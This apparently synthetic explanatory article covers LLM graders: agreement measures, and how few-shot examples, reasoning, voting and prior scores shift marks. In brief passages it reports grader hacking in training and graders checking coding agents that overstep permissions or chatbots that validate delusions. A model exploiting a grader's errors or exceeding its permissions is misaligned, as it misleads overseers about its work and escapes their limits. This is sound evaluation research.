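# When more demonstrations or sampled reasoning make model-based grading worse

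## What does a model grader do, and what counts as agreeing with people?

A model grader is a language model that scores or compares answers, which may come from another model or from people, such as students sitting an exam. Researchers also call it a large language model (LLM) judge, an evaluator or an autorater. Model graders spread quickly after 2023 because human marking is slow and expensive, and ordinary software cannot mark essays or medical advice, where many different answers deserve credit.

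Developers usually check a grader against human judges. If its marks differ too much from theirs, the natural remedy is to show it some marked answers, let it reason before marking, or have it mark each answer several times and take a vote. All of these use extra inference compute, which is computation done when a model runs rather than when it is trained. Each sometimes lowers agreement with people, and whether it does can depend on how developers measure agreement.

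### Scoring one answer, comparing two

Most graders follow one of two set-ups described in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). In single-answer grading, the grader receives a question, one answer and instructions, and returns a mark. The instructions normally include a scale and often a rubric (a list of what earns credit). The prompt may also contain a reference solution. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), the prompt asked the model for a whole number between zero and the marks available, and told it to credit correct methods that the reference solution did not use. The model returned only that number. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to a product that the company is now phasing out, describes a grader that returns a list of reasoning steps as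 well as a number.

In pairwise comparison, the grader receives a question and two answers, and returns the better answer or a tie. Many graders lean towards whichever answer comes first, so Zheng's team ran each comparison twice, swapping the order the second time, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

Marking answers one at a time and comparing them in pairs both have drawbacks. A single mark may miss a small difference that a direct comparison would catch, and marks tend to shift when a developer switches to a new grading model. But comparing every pair takes many more judgements, since 10 answers make 45 pairs and 100 answers make 4,950. A comparison also doesn't measure absolute quality, so the better of two failing essays still wins. This is roughly why *RealMath-Eval* (2026) links pairwise grading with collecting preferences, and single marks with rubrics and feedback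 to students.

The grading format and scale also affect the verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that the marks a grader gives single answers can contradict its choices between pairs. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six models rated the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The models' ratings were closest to the students' on the 0–5 scale and furthest from them on the 0–10 scale.

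### Where people use graders

Benchmarks were the first large use of model graders. Some now cover work that takes experts a long time to judge. For GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, one expert comparison took over an hour on average. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) trained a pairwise grader as a cheaper substitute but still recommend human experts.

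Graders also supply rewards in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to give the kinds of answer that score higher. Software can check the answer to a sum, but not most medical or scientific advice. For such questions, *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes a method in which one model writes a rubric of 7 to 20 items from a reference answer, and the rubric then determines the reward. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a grader gives marks from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, and the reward is the mean mark multiplied by five. Grading mistakes do more harm in training than on a benchmark, because the model being trained can learn to exploit them. OpenAI calls this grader hacking, and it shows up as answers that score well with the grader but badly with human experts.

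Education has a large literature on model grading. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found 65 studies that compared model marks with human marks on essays, nearly all from 2024 and 2025. Yeadon and colleagues note that England's exam regulator, Ofqual, does not accept AI as the sole marker.

Finally, developers use graders to check what AI systems do. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three graders on chatbot replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. One criterion was whether the reply validated a delusion. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) examines whether graders can spot when coding agents, which write and run software with some independence, overstep their permissions.

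### Three ways to give a grader more

A demonstration is an already graded example in the grader's prompt. A zero-shot prompt has none, a few-shot prompt has a handful, and a many-shot prompt has dozens or more. A few marked scripts can show how generous a particular group of markers was in practice, which a rubric cannot do even if it reserves marks above 70 for excellent work. OpenAI's guide recommends examples of great, fair and poor answers.

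Reasoning before the mark, or chain of thought, should help for a different reason. A language model produces text in order, so a mark that comes first cannot draw on an explanation that comes after it. A grader that first works through the criteria, or solves the problem itself, can base its mark on that work. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 misjudged an elementary maths problem it could solve when asked separately, because the answers in the prompt had misled it. They then tried asking the grader to work out its own answer before looking for faults. Newer reasoning models produce such reasoning by default, and a thinking budget limits its length, either as a number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or as an effort setting such as low, medium or high.

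*Rating Roulette* (2025) documents graders that give the same answer different marks on different runs. A developer can reduce this noise by grading several times and either keeping the most common verdict, which is majority voting, or taking the average mark. If a grader is right 70% of the time and its errors on separate runs are independent, the majority of three runs is right 78% of the time. This gain depends on the errors being independent, because voting can't correct an error that recurs on every run. One response is to combine different models instead of repeated runs of one, as in *Judging the Judges* (2026), where a group of graders provides a training reward.

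### Measures of agreement

For comparisons, the simplest measure of agreement is accuracy on preference pairs, the share of pairs in which the grader picks the answer people preferred. Each item in a test set such as *RewardBench* (2024) has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one, so random guessing scores 50%. Agreement rates also depend on how ties are treated. Human judges on MT-Bench, Zheng's set of 80 two-part questions, agreed with each other on 63% of comparisons with ties included and 81% with ties excluded.

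Raw agreement of this kind can flatter a grader, because two judges will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which luck alone would make them agree, given how often each judge uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. By a common convention, 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which covers Brazilian university entrance exams, two human reviewers gave the same verdict on 94.5% of rubric items. Their kappa was 0.82, which implies about 69% agreement by chance. Chance agreement was this high because one of the two possible verdicts was much more common than the other.

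The correction for chance agreement has the largest effect when one verdict is rare. If people find violations in two of 100 runs of a coding agent, and a grader flags two other runs instead, the grader agrees with people on 96 runs, but its kappa is about −0.02. That kappa fairly reflects the grader's ability to find violations, but with so few violations, one or two cases can change it greatly. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, several graders had kappas near or below zero on rare kinds of violation despite high raw agreement.

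Chance agreement may not explain the whole gap between a grader's accuracy and its kappa. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 graders on MT-Bench. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, with an accuracy of 85%. The paper attributes the difference to chance agreement, but with three possible verdicts and chance agreement of one third, an accuracy of 85% would give a kappa of about 0.77. Ties probably explain much of the remaining gap, since the accuracy figure leaves out pairs that people had called ties and the kappa appears to include them.

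Marks on a scale need a measure that treats a near miss as better than a wild one. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) does this by squaring the gap between the two marks:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared gap between paired marks}}{\text{average squared gap if the marks were paired at random}}$$

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), the usual measure of agreement for essays, weights each disagreement by the square of the gap between the two marks, so a gap of four marks counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. The QWK values that Li, Chen and colleagues collected range from 0.00 to 0.97, so agreement depends heavily on the task, the model and the prompt.

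Spearman correlation looks only at order. It replaces each mark with its rank, lets tied answers share a rank, and correlates the two sets of ranks. The result is 1 if the grader and the people order the answers identically and −1 if the orders are exact opposites. Mean absolute error ignores order and averages the distance between marks: for $n$ answers with grader marks $g_i$ and human marks $h_i$,

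$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |g_i - h_i|$$

### Five essays, two graders

Suppose human markers give five essays 58, 60, 62, 64 and 66, and two graders mark the same essays.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Marks | 40, 42, 44, 46, 48 | 63, 61, 62, 63, 61 |
| Mean absolute error | 18 | 2.4 |
| Spearman correlation | 1.00 | −0.32 |
| Pairs in the human order | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10, with 2 ties |
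| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.05 | −0.18 |

Grader A marks all five essays 18 marks too low but ranks them in the right order. Grader B is never more than five marks off, but only because it gives every essay a mark close to the human average. It ranks the worst essay joint first and the best joint last.

Suppose A and B are the same grader before and after a change to its prompt. The error has fallen by 87%, so a developer who looked only at error would call the change a success, even though the grader can no longer tell better essays from worse ones. This new fault is also harder to correct than the original one, because adding 18 to each of A's marks makes them perfect, but no constant added to B's marks will put the essays in order.

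The better grader depends on the job. With a pass mark of 50, A fails five students whom the human markers passed, while B passes them all. For awarding a prize, though, A is ideal and B is useless. *BenGER* (2026), on the marking of German legal reasoning, reports several measures because a consistently strict grader can correlate highly with human markers while giving marks far from theirs. QWK does not settle the choice either, because it is poor for both graders and does not show that one of them needs only a simple correction.

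### People disagree too

All these measures treat human judgment as the standard, but human judges also disagree with each other, and how much they disagree depends heavily on the task. *MKA* (2026) uses pass/fail criteria about checkable facts, such as whether a computed value is correct. People agreed with each other 99.8% of the time, and the grader agreed with them 96.2% of the time. On GDPval, where experts also weigh style and presentation, the experts agreed with each other on 71% of comparisons and the grader agreed with them on 66%. The GDPval grader's lower score therefore doesn't mean it is the worse grader. Disagreement also clusters on particular items, as *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found for software tasks. An overall figure can hide this clustering, which can distort comparisons between graders.

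A grader can agree with people more often than people agree with each other, although human agreement is often called the ceiling. On MT-Bench comparisons without ties, GPT-4 agreed with human judges 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. This doesn't require superhuman judgment. If each person independently sides with the majority 90% of the time, two people agree with each other on 82% of items, while a grader that always sides with the majority agrees with a randomly chosen person on 90%, the highest rate any grader could reach in this example.

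Averaging several human judges raises the limit on agreement because their quirks partly cancel out. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, single graders correlated with single people at about 0.65, but the mean of three graders correlated with the mean of three people at 0.78.

Even the average of several people's marks is sometimes an unreliable standard for judging a grader. In Yeadon and colleagues' study, five experienced markers at Durham University marked physics essays, and the average Spearman correlation between pairs of markers was 0.054, close to what random ordering would give. If the markers' errors were independent, a standard reliability formula implies that a grader with perfect knowledge of the essays' quality would still correlate with the five-marker average at only about 0.47.

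## Do graded examples in the prompt help or hurt?

In most studies that compare model marks with human marks, a few graded examples improve a grader slightly on average, and further examples add little. But some examples make a grader too generous, and others improve its marks on one exam question but worsen them on the next. Several well-known experiments measured something other than agreement with human marks, usually whether the grader repeats its own verdicts.

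### Steadier verdicts

In an early test in 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions in MT-Bench twice. They then measured each grader's consistency, the share of answer pairs on which its verdict stayed the same when the two answers swapped places. Adding three graded examples to the grader's prompt (a win for the first answer, a win for the second, and a tie) raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5% and Claude-v1's from 23.8% to 63.7%.

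Adding graded examples to the prompt left GPT-4's agreement with people about the same. One likely reason is that GPT-4 had written the verdicts in the examples, so they gave it no new information about human preferences. In GPT-3.5, the examples shifted the bias from the first answer to the second. It favoured the first answer in 50.0% of pairs and the second in 1.2% without examples, compared with 16.2% and 28.7% with them. The longer prompts also cost four times as much, and the team went back to zero-shot prompts for its main experiments.

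Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used many more examples, up to 512, in *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* They had GPT-4o mark solutions to school maths problems on a scale of 1 to 10. Without examples, two gradings of the same solution gave different marks almost half the time. They tried one prompt containing solutions with marks and reasons that GPT-4o had produced earlier, and another containing mostly unmarked solutions, plus four marked ones to show the format.

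Consistency rose with the number of marked solutions up to 256, then stopped rising. Adding unmarked solutions made almost no difference. Those solutions lacked both marks and written reasons, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons.

Song and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to compare the explanations it had written with and without examples. It chose the ones written with examples more often, even after the team corrected for the order and labels of the two texts, and this preference was still growing at 512 examples. But no person marked anything in this experiment, and the same model wrote the examples, did the grading and judged the results. Consistent marks can also be useless, as they would be if a grader gave every solution a 7, although the paper argues that consistency may be enough because fully accurate marks are hard to get.

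*Beyond the Surface* (2025) measured how often three models, acting as graders, preferred their own answers to another model's. Adding examples changed this rate by at most four percentage points across six match-ups. That measure does not involve people either, and a stable rate can hide changes on individual answers that cancel out. The claim that examples don't improve agreement with people therefore rests mainly on the 2023 test of GPT-4.

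### The first few examples

Experiments that use human marks are mostly more favourable to graded examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders*, Zhao, Silva and Poulsen (2025) tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1-preview on short student answers. Instructor-marked examples made the models more accurate, and examples retrieved to match the answer worked better than random ones. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) describes an essay-scoring study by Huang and Wilson that compared GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 with trained markers. Structured prompts and examples raised agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK).

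The gain from adding graded examples soon levels off. *AltRA-Test* (2026) tried zero to fifteen random examples on five datasets, using a statistic that measures whether a grader could replace a human annotator. In most cases the statistic changed little after three to five examples, although two Gemini models were still improving at fifteen on one dataset. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Short Answer Grading with Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), going from zero to three examples usually helped, but going from three to six raised agreement on some parts of the rubric and lowered it on others. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding more of the marked essays most similar to the one being graded did not raise QWK.

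Using more examples doesn't necessarily make grading worse. In *Noise-Response Calibration* (2026), twenty examples slightly raised all three models' average scores on the grading tasks: GPT-4o's rose from 0.483 to 0.523, GPT-4o-mini's from 0.412 to 0.443, and GPT-5-nano's from 0.487 to 0.515.

The effect of extra examples can also depend on the measure of agreement. *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026) had models assign reading levels to texts from four collections, a task that resembles grading in that it places each text on an ordered scale. With no examples, the average rank correlation with the correct levels was 0.603. One example per level raised it to 0.646, and further examples lowered it slightly, to 0.640 and then 0.634. However, the share of texts that received exactly the right level kept rising in all four collections.

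On Newsela, the collection with the longest texts, rank correlation fell at every step, from 0.797 to 0.751, while exact matches increased. On the short texts of WeeBit, rank correlation rose at every step, from 0.553 to 0.642. Text length may explain the difference, but four collections are too few to establish that. The first example added 0.016 to the rank correlation for models that reason by default, compared with 0.080 when a model gave the level directly.

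An overall gain can also hide losses on individual exam questions. In *How well can LLMs Grade Essays in Arabic?*, Ghazawi and Simpson (2025) had GPT-4 mark university students' answers to twelve questions from 0 to 5. With three examples of each mark in the prompt, 18 in all, QWK across the whole dataset rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but it fell on seven of the twelve questions. It dropped from 0.68 to 0.47 on one biotechnology question and rose from 0.61 to 0.93 on one chemistry question.

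These results are compatible because the overall figure also rises when a grader gives higher marks on questions that students found easier. Examples could teach the grader to do this without helping it distinguish between two answers to the same question. A developer who checked only the overall figure would have missed the losses, though some of them may be noise, since the test split has only 16 to 42 essays per question.

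### Which examples, and in what order

Yoshida (2024), in *The Impact of Example Selection in Few-shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring*, kept the essays fixed and varied the examples. The 72 essays came from people learning English, and experts had rated a third of them high, a third medium and a third low. Six versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored every essay with 118 prompts. One prompt had no examples. The others had one, two or three examples, covering every sequence of high, medium and low ratings, with three sets of example essays for each sequence.

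The choice of examples changed QWK much more in GPT-3.5 than in GPT-4. The last example in the prompt had the clearest effect on marks. Yoshida's regression coefficients imply that ending on a high-rated essay instead of a low-rated one, with the overall mix unchanged, raised GPT-3.5's marks by about 0.3 to 0.4 on a five-point rubric. The same change raised marks by about 0.06 for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and had no significant effect for the January 2024 version.

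Yoshida also reports that marks shift towards the most common mark among the examples, but this effect is weaker and less consistent. More low-rated examples slightly lowered the marks given by the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 but slightly raised those given by the January 2024 version. The mix of examples had no significant effect on GPT-4's marks.

This kind of pull can help a grader that already errs in the opposite direction. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 tended to mark too high, and ending the examples with a weak essay improved its agreement with the experts. The November 2023 version tended to mark too low, and the same ending reduced its agreement. Yoshida notes that this explanation does not fit all the results.

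Yoshida's experiment also provides direct evidence that examples can make a grader worse. The January 2024 version of GPT-4 agreed best with the experts when it had no examples. This is weak evidence about current graders, because it comes from 72 essays and a model that is now almost three years old. It does show that a newer model may need different examples from its predecessor, or no examples.

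The marks attached to the examples explained less than 40% of the variation in QWK for five of the six models, so the content of the examples probably matters too. In *CLEV* (2025), three examples raised a grader's macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each type of verdict equal weight, by 2%. But the grader sometimes copied the reasoning in the examples when a question needed a different approach.

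Picking examples that resemble the answer being graded worked for Zhao, Silva and Poulsen, but it may also select examples that deserve a very different mark, because a correct answer and a plausible misconception can use nearly the same words (*Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading*, 2026).

### Too many accepted answers

Developers often choose good answers as examples, so most verdicts in the prompt are favourable. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested how this affects a grader that can only accept or reject answers. The grader, Llama 3.1 8B, received only text and judged whether another model's answers to questions about videos matched reference answers. Two people also judged 200 answers from each of two benchmarks, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements.

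The answers stayed the same, and only the four examples in the grader's prompt changed. One set had one "yes" verdict and three "no" verdicts, two sets had two of each, and one set had three "yes" and one "no". The table shows the results on NExT-QA, where the human judges accepted 56.5% of answers. The last two columns are derived from the published error counts.

| "Yes" verdicts among the examples | Answers the grader accepted | False accepts | False rejects | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
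|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 68.5% | 0.36 |
| 50%, first set | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 59.0% | 0.17 |
| 50%, second set | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 65.5% | 0.30 |
| 75% | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 63.5% | 0.19 |

When 75% of the examples were graded "yes", the grader accepted 86.0% of answers, almost 30 percentage points more than people did. On the second benchmark, MSVD-QA, it accepted 83.0%, while people accepted 63.5%. With every other set of examples, its acceptance rate was within 2.5 points of the human rate on both benchmarks.

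Raw agreement barely changes. At 63.5%, it is between the figures for the two balanced sets. With the "yes" examples, the grader accepted many more bad answers but rejected far fewer good ones, so the changes mostly offset each other. On a benchmark, the model under test would seem to improve by almost 30 points even though its answers stayed the same.

Ahmad and colleagues call the effect directional because three "no" examples out of four did not push the acceptance rate below the human rate. They suggest that the grader already tends to answer "yes", so "yes" examples reinforce this tendency, while "no" examples first have to offset it. The balanced sets show little sign of such a tendency, since their acceptance rates were sometimes slightly above the human rate and sometimes slightly below.

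The evidence for a one-way effect is also thin. Only one set of examples had 75% "yes" verdicts, and its mix of question types differed from the other sets. Runs with a single example offer some support, since acceptance rates were 5.1 and 7.4 points higher with "yes" examples than with "no" examples. But the experiment covers only one small grader and no skew beyond 75%. A set of four "no" examples might well make the same grader too strict.

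Acceptance rates also depended heavily on which single example was used. On NExT-QA, they ranged from 53.1% to 71.2% across five examples, compared with 55.1% with no example. Testing only the first example would have shown a rise of 16 points, but the average rise over all five was 5.9 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The model answering the questions also received the example in these runs, so the grader accounts for only part of the spread. Ahmad and colleagues recommend balancing the verdicts and averaging over at least four sets of examples.

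### Examples alongside a rubric

The experiments above often add examples to written instructions, which makes it hard to tell what each contributes. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (Poličar, Curk and colleagues, 2025) tested the two separately and together in a bioinformatics course at the University of Ljubljana. Teaching assistants and six models marked the same 670 student answers to 36 questions. The models received a rubric, up to ten marked answers, or both. The team chose the examples to cover different combinations of rubric criteria, such as answers that met one criterion but missed another.

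The models were too strict with only the rubric, crediting fewer criteria than the teaching assistants did, and too generous with only the examples. When the prompt included both, their grading fell between these extremes and came closest to the teaching assistants' standard. The models and teaching assistants agreed on a similar share of criteria under all three prompts, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The combined prompt was therefore better mainly because its errors were more evenly split between too strict and too generous.

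The difference was larger on difficult questions. Grading with examples alone was satisfactory on simple questions, where most students write much the same thing and a new answer will probably resemble one of the examples, but it was markedly worse on hard and open-ended questions. Poličar and colleagues suggest that answers to these questions vary too much for ten examples to cover, and conclude that they need a rubric.

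This result is limited because only six of the 36 questions were hard or open-ended. The team had also refined its rubrics by comparing GPT-4o's marks with the teaching assistants' marks on the same set of answers, which probably gave the prompts with a rubric an advantage.

### Steeper losses on other tasks

The largest losses from adding examples come from tasks other than grading. In *LAMUS* (2026), Llama 3 8B sorted passages from US court decisions into six types of legal argument. Its accuracy fell from 67.23% with no examples to 53.94% with 100. *LAMUS* attributes the drop to a mismatch between the examples, which described generic legal situations, and the test passages, which came from Texas criminal courts.

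*Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026) reports that adding examples to the prompt lowered performance in 12 of 21 combinations of model and task. The largest drop was 26 percentage points, for Qwen 3 235B on classifying case outcomes. Some outcomes were much rarer than others, and the paper suggests that examples of rare outcomes may have led models to predict them too often.

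Both explanations could apply to grading. A developer might use marked scripts from last year's exam as examples, or show equal numbers of passes and fails when nearly everyone passes. But none of the grading studies above found a decline as large and steady as the one in *LAMUS*. The evidence of harm in grading is more specific: some graders became too generous, agreement fell on particular questions, and a few models did better with no examples. There is little evidence outside classification that agreement generally falls as examples are added.

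The levelling-off after a few examples is better supported for graders, but it may partly result from averaging. *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples* (2025) tested general language tasks, adding up to twenty examples one at a time in many selections and orders. On average, most of the improvement came within the first eight examples. Individual sequences did not level off at any fixed number, and a single badly chosen example could make a model perform worse than it did with none. A developer who reuses one prompt has only one such sequence, so the average curve is a poor guide to whether that prompt has too many or too few examples.

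## Why can examples move the marks without improving the ranking?

A graded example can show a grader what human markers reward, but the grader's own marks may also drift towards the example's mark, regardless of the quality of the new answer. Psychologists call this anchoring. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) recounts the classic experiment on people, in which a wheel of fortune stopped at 10 or 65 before participants estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Those who saw 10 typically answered 25%, and those who saw 65 typically answered 45%.

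A simple formula shows how anchoring could change marks but not their order. Suppose a grader would give answer $i$ the mark $g_i$ without examples, the marks on the examples average $a$, and the pull has a strength $w$ between 0 and 1. The new mark is

$$m_i = (1-w)\,g_i + w\,a$$

If $a$ is 64 and $w$ is 0.5, marks of 40 and 48 become 52 and 56. Both are closer to 64 and the gap between them has halved, but the second answer still ranks higher. If human marks also average about 64, the absolute error falls sharply while the Spearman correlation stays the same, unless rounding creates ties.

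### The Durham essays

The essay part of Yeadon and colleagues' physics study shows this pattern. Each script contained five essays of about 300 words, each worth 20 marks, on topics such as interpretations of quantum mechanics. Students wrote some scripts and AI models wrote others, and the five human markers did not know which were which.

GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 then marked the same essays with three different prompts. The blind prompt had no mark scheme. The guided prompt included the notes the human markers had used, which listed course content and ideas an essay might mention. The anchored prompt added five exemplar essays with their average human marks. The exemplars came from scripts at the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, and removing those scripts left 55 scripts, or 275 essays. The team also averaged the five models' marks to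 get a committee mark.

| | Blind | Guided | Anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the models' marks (out of 100) | 52.4 | 53.6 | 64.0 |
| Standard deviation of the models' marks | 11.0 | 9.8 | 4.3 |
| Committee's mean absolute error | 13.42 | 12.86 | 3.16 |
| Committee's Spearman correlation with people | 0.088 | −0.044 | 0.034 |

The human marks averaged 66.3, so nearly all of the blind error came from the models marking too harshly. The exemplars removed most of that harshness, and every model's error fell, with Gemini's dropping from 25.1 to 3.4. But under every condition, the correlation between the human ranking and each model or committee ranking was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

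The anchored committee's error was less than half the average gap between two human markers, which was 6.84. But the scripts' average human marks were so close together that a grader could probably have had a lower error without reading them. The exemplars had human marks of 12.2, 13.0, 13.4, 13.6 and 14.2 out of 20, or 61 to 71 out of 100. Given the percentiles they came from, about nine in ten scripts had an average human mark in that range. If those averages roughly followed a bell curve, giving every script 66 would have produced an error of about 2.4, lower than the committee's.

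The experiment doesn't show that exemplars harmed the ranking, because the models barely agreed with the human order to begin with. The human markers disagreed so much that even a perfect grader would have reached only the 0.47 correlation calculated earlier. A mediocre grader, whose marks correlated with true quality at 0.5, would have reached about 0.24, which is inside the anchored committee's 95% confidence interval of −0.22 to 0.28. The study's 55 scripts are therefore enough to rule out an excellent ranking but not a mediocre one.

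When the team repeated DeepSeek-V3.2's blind marking six times, its rankings correlated with each other at 0.82 but with the human ranking at only 0.15 on average. Random variation between runs therefore doesn't explain the poor ranking. DeepSeek was consistently ordering the scripts by something that the average human mark barely reflects.

### Questions with a checkable answer

The same models did much better on structured physics questions. On 771 answers to Durham exam questions, each model's marks had a Spearman correlation above 0.6 with the human marks, even without a solution in the prompt.

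Yeadon and colleagues also used 1,151 questions from textbooks and English school exams to test the effect of putting a wrong solution in the prompt. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 corrupt each correct solution, for example by changing its sign or multiplying it by ten. The committee's average error, as a share of the marks available, was 0.127 with no solution, 0.083 with the correct one and 0.316 with the false one. In five cases, all five models gave zero to an answer that human markers had given full marks.

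A false solution changed the ranking less than the marks. The committee's correlation was 0.849 with no solution and 0.772 with a false one. GPT-5.2's correlation fell further, from 0.803 to 0.640, so Yeadon and colleagues' description of the rank order as intact is too strong for some individual models. A false solution lowers the marks of right answers but leaves wrong answers near zero, so it can also make the ranking less accurate.

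A model can check a physics answer against the physics it learned in training, which gives it a basis for ranking answers that doesn't depend on the prompt. The essays gave the model much less to check. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote all the answers to the structured questions, and each of the 1,151 questions had only one answer. The correlations therefore compare answers to different questions rather than several students' answers to the same question.

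### Separating the standard from the number

In the Durham study, each exemplar essay came with its mark, so the results can't show whether the essays or their marks changed the marks the models gave. It would help to test two more prompts, one with the same essays but shuffled marks, and one with the marks alone. If either reduced the error as much as the real exemplars did, the models were probably using the numbers and not the link between essays and marks. The exemplars would also need a wider range of marks, since shuffling marks that all fall between 12.2 and 14.2 would change little.

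Lail and Markham (2026) ran a related test in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*. Their graders marked four answers to each of 1,753 prompts from RewardBench 2, and succeeded on a prompt only if the correct answer got the highest mark outright. Accuracy was 71.7% without an example. Adding one good answer with its mark raised it to 72.4%, whether that answer came from the same category as the prompt, such as maths, or a different one, such as safety. If the example taught graders what makes a good maths answer, a maths example should help more on maths prompts, so Lail and Markham conclude that the example mainly helps to set the scale.

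However, these differences are smaller than the margin of error, which is about two points. The marks on the examples also came from a model, so they contained no information about human standards. When Lail and Markham averaged eight gradings of each answer, adding an example made almost no difference.

Examples sometimes improve the ranking. In *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024), ChatGPT received two marked essays, one from the lower part of the scale and one from the higher part. Its correlation with a human rater rose from 0.36 to 0.65 on one essay task and from 0.28 to 0.50 on another. Moving marks towards a shared number would not produce gains that large, so the examples probably helped ChatGPT recognise what the rater valued. With a single example, Llama's correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.69 on the first task but rose from 0.49 to 0.52 on the second.

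The labels in examples can also override what a model has inferred about an item. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six small base models (models trained only to predict text) by giving them eight labelled descriptions of cats and dogs, then a new one to label. The models labelled descriptions of dogs correctly 51% to 86% of the time when the examples' labels were balanced, but at most 12% of the time when all eight labels were "cat". In a version with four animals, random labels did much less harm than identical ones, leaving accuracy at 45% to 73%.

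Liu looked inside one of these models, Llama 3.2 1B. Its middle layers still encoded the correct answer almost every time, but later layers replaced it with the label from the examples. A grader could lose information about quality in the same way, between assessing an answer and producing a mark. This is a guess, because Liu tested only simple classification in models of up to 8 billion parameters.

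### Marks already attached to the answer

The largest experiment on anchoring in graders used earlier marks for the same answer as anchors, rather than examples. Kapetanovic and colleagues at Infobip had GPT-5.2 write one competent but unexceptional answer to each of 20 tasks covering summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight models graded these answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

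The plain prompt contained the task, the answer and a rubric. Another prompt added that the answer was a revision. The anchored prompt also included an attempt number and a prior score, which the team drew at random between 0 and 3.99. The score was therefore unrelated to the answer's quality, but nothing in the prompt revealed this.

The team attempted 192,000 gradings, and 185,271 returned a usable mark. Compared with the plain prompt, the anchored prompt lowered the average mark by more than chance would explain in every model except Llama 3.1 8B. Among those seven models, the drop ranged from 0.03 points for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. Marks for code review barely moved on average. The gradings covered only 20 different answers, so the results may not carry over to other tasks.

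When GPT-4.1 graded one creative-writing answer with the plain prompt, its mark had a 93% probability of beginning with a 5. When the prompt included any of four prior scores from 1.0 to 3.9, that probability was practically zero, and the mark began with a 4. If GPT-4.1 had averaged its own mark with the prior score, as in the formula above, a prior score of 1 would have lowered the mark more than a prior score of 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues call this response threshold-like, because the presence of the prior score and the details around it mattered much more than its value.

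The pattern varies by model and task. Llama 3.2 3B showed a weaker version, and two larger Llama models did not show it. GPT-4.1 itself responded differently on a summarisation task, where each extra point in the prior score raised the mark it gave by about 0.27.

On that summarisation task, the team also tried two remedies: making GPT-4.1 reason through each criterion before marking, and telling it to disregard prior scores. The anchored prompt lowered the model's mark by 0.43 points with no remedy, by 0.63 with reasoning, and by 0.46 with the instruction to disregard prior scores. The drop was larger with reasoning mainly because reasoning raised the mark on the plain prompt from 4.25 to 4.46. With the anchored prompt, the mark was about 3.8 with or without reasoning. The instruction to disregard prior scores stopped the mark from rising and falling with the prior score, but it did not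 prevent the overall drop.

Labels from an earlier review had a similar effect. The team had GPT-4.1 re-sort 219 commercial messages that an older classifier had sorted correctly. Its accuracy fell from 76% to 68% when the prompt presented a randomly chosen wrong label as the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1 had sorted 167 of the messages correctly without a label, and it switched to the prompt's wrong label on 17 of those. The warning helped more in this test. When the prompt included it, accuracy was 74% both with and without the wrong label.

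A prior score is evidence about the answer under review, whereas the mark on a demonstration belongs to a different answer. A human reviewer might also look more critically at work that a colleague had already failed. Because every prior score was a fail, and no prompt contained an irrelevant number for comparison, the experiment can't separate a pull towards the number from a more critical reading of failed work. It also didn't test few-shot prompts, so the effects of example order and label balance described earlier are more direct evidence that demonstrations can move a grader's marks.

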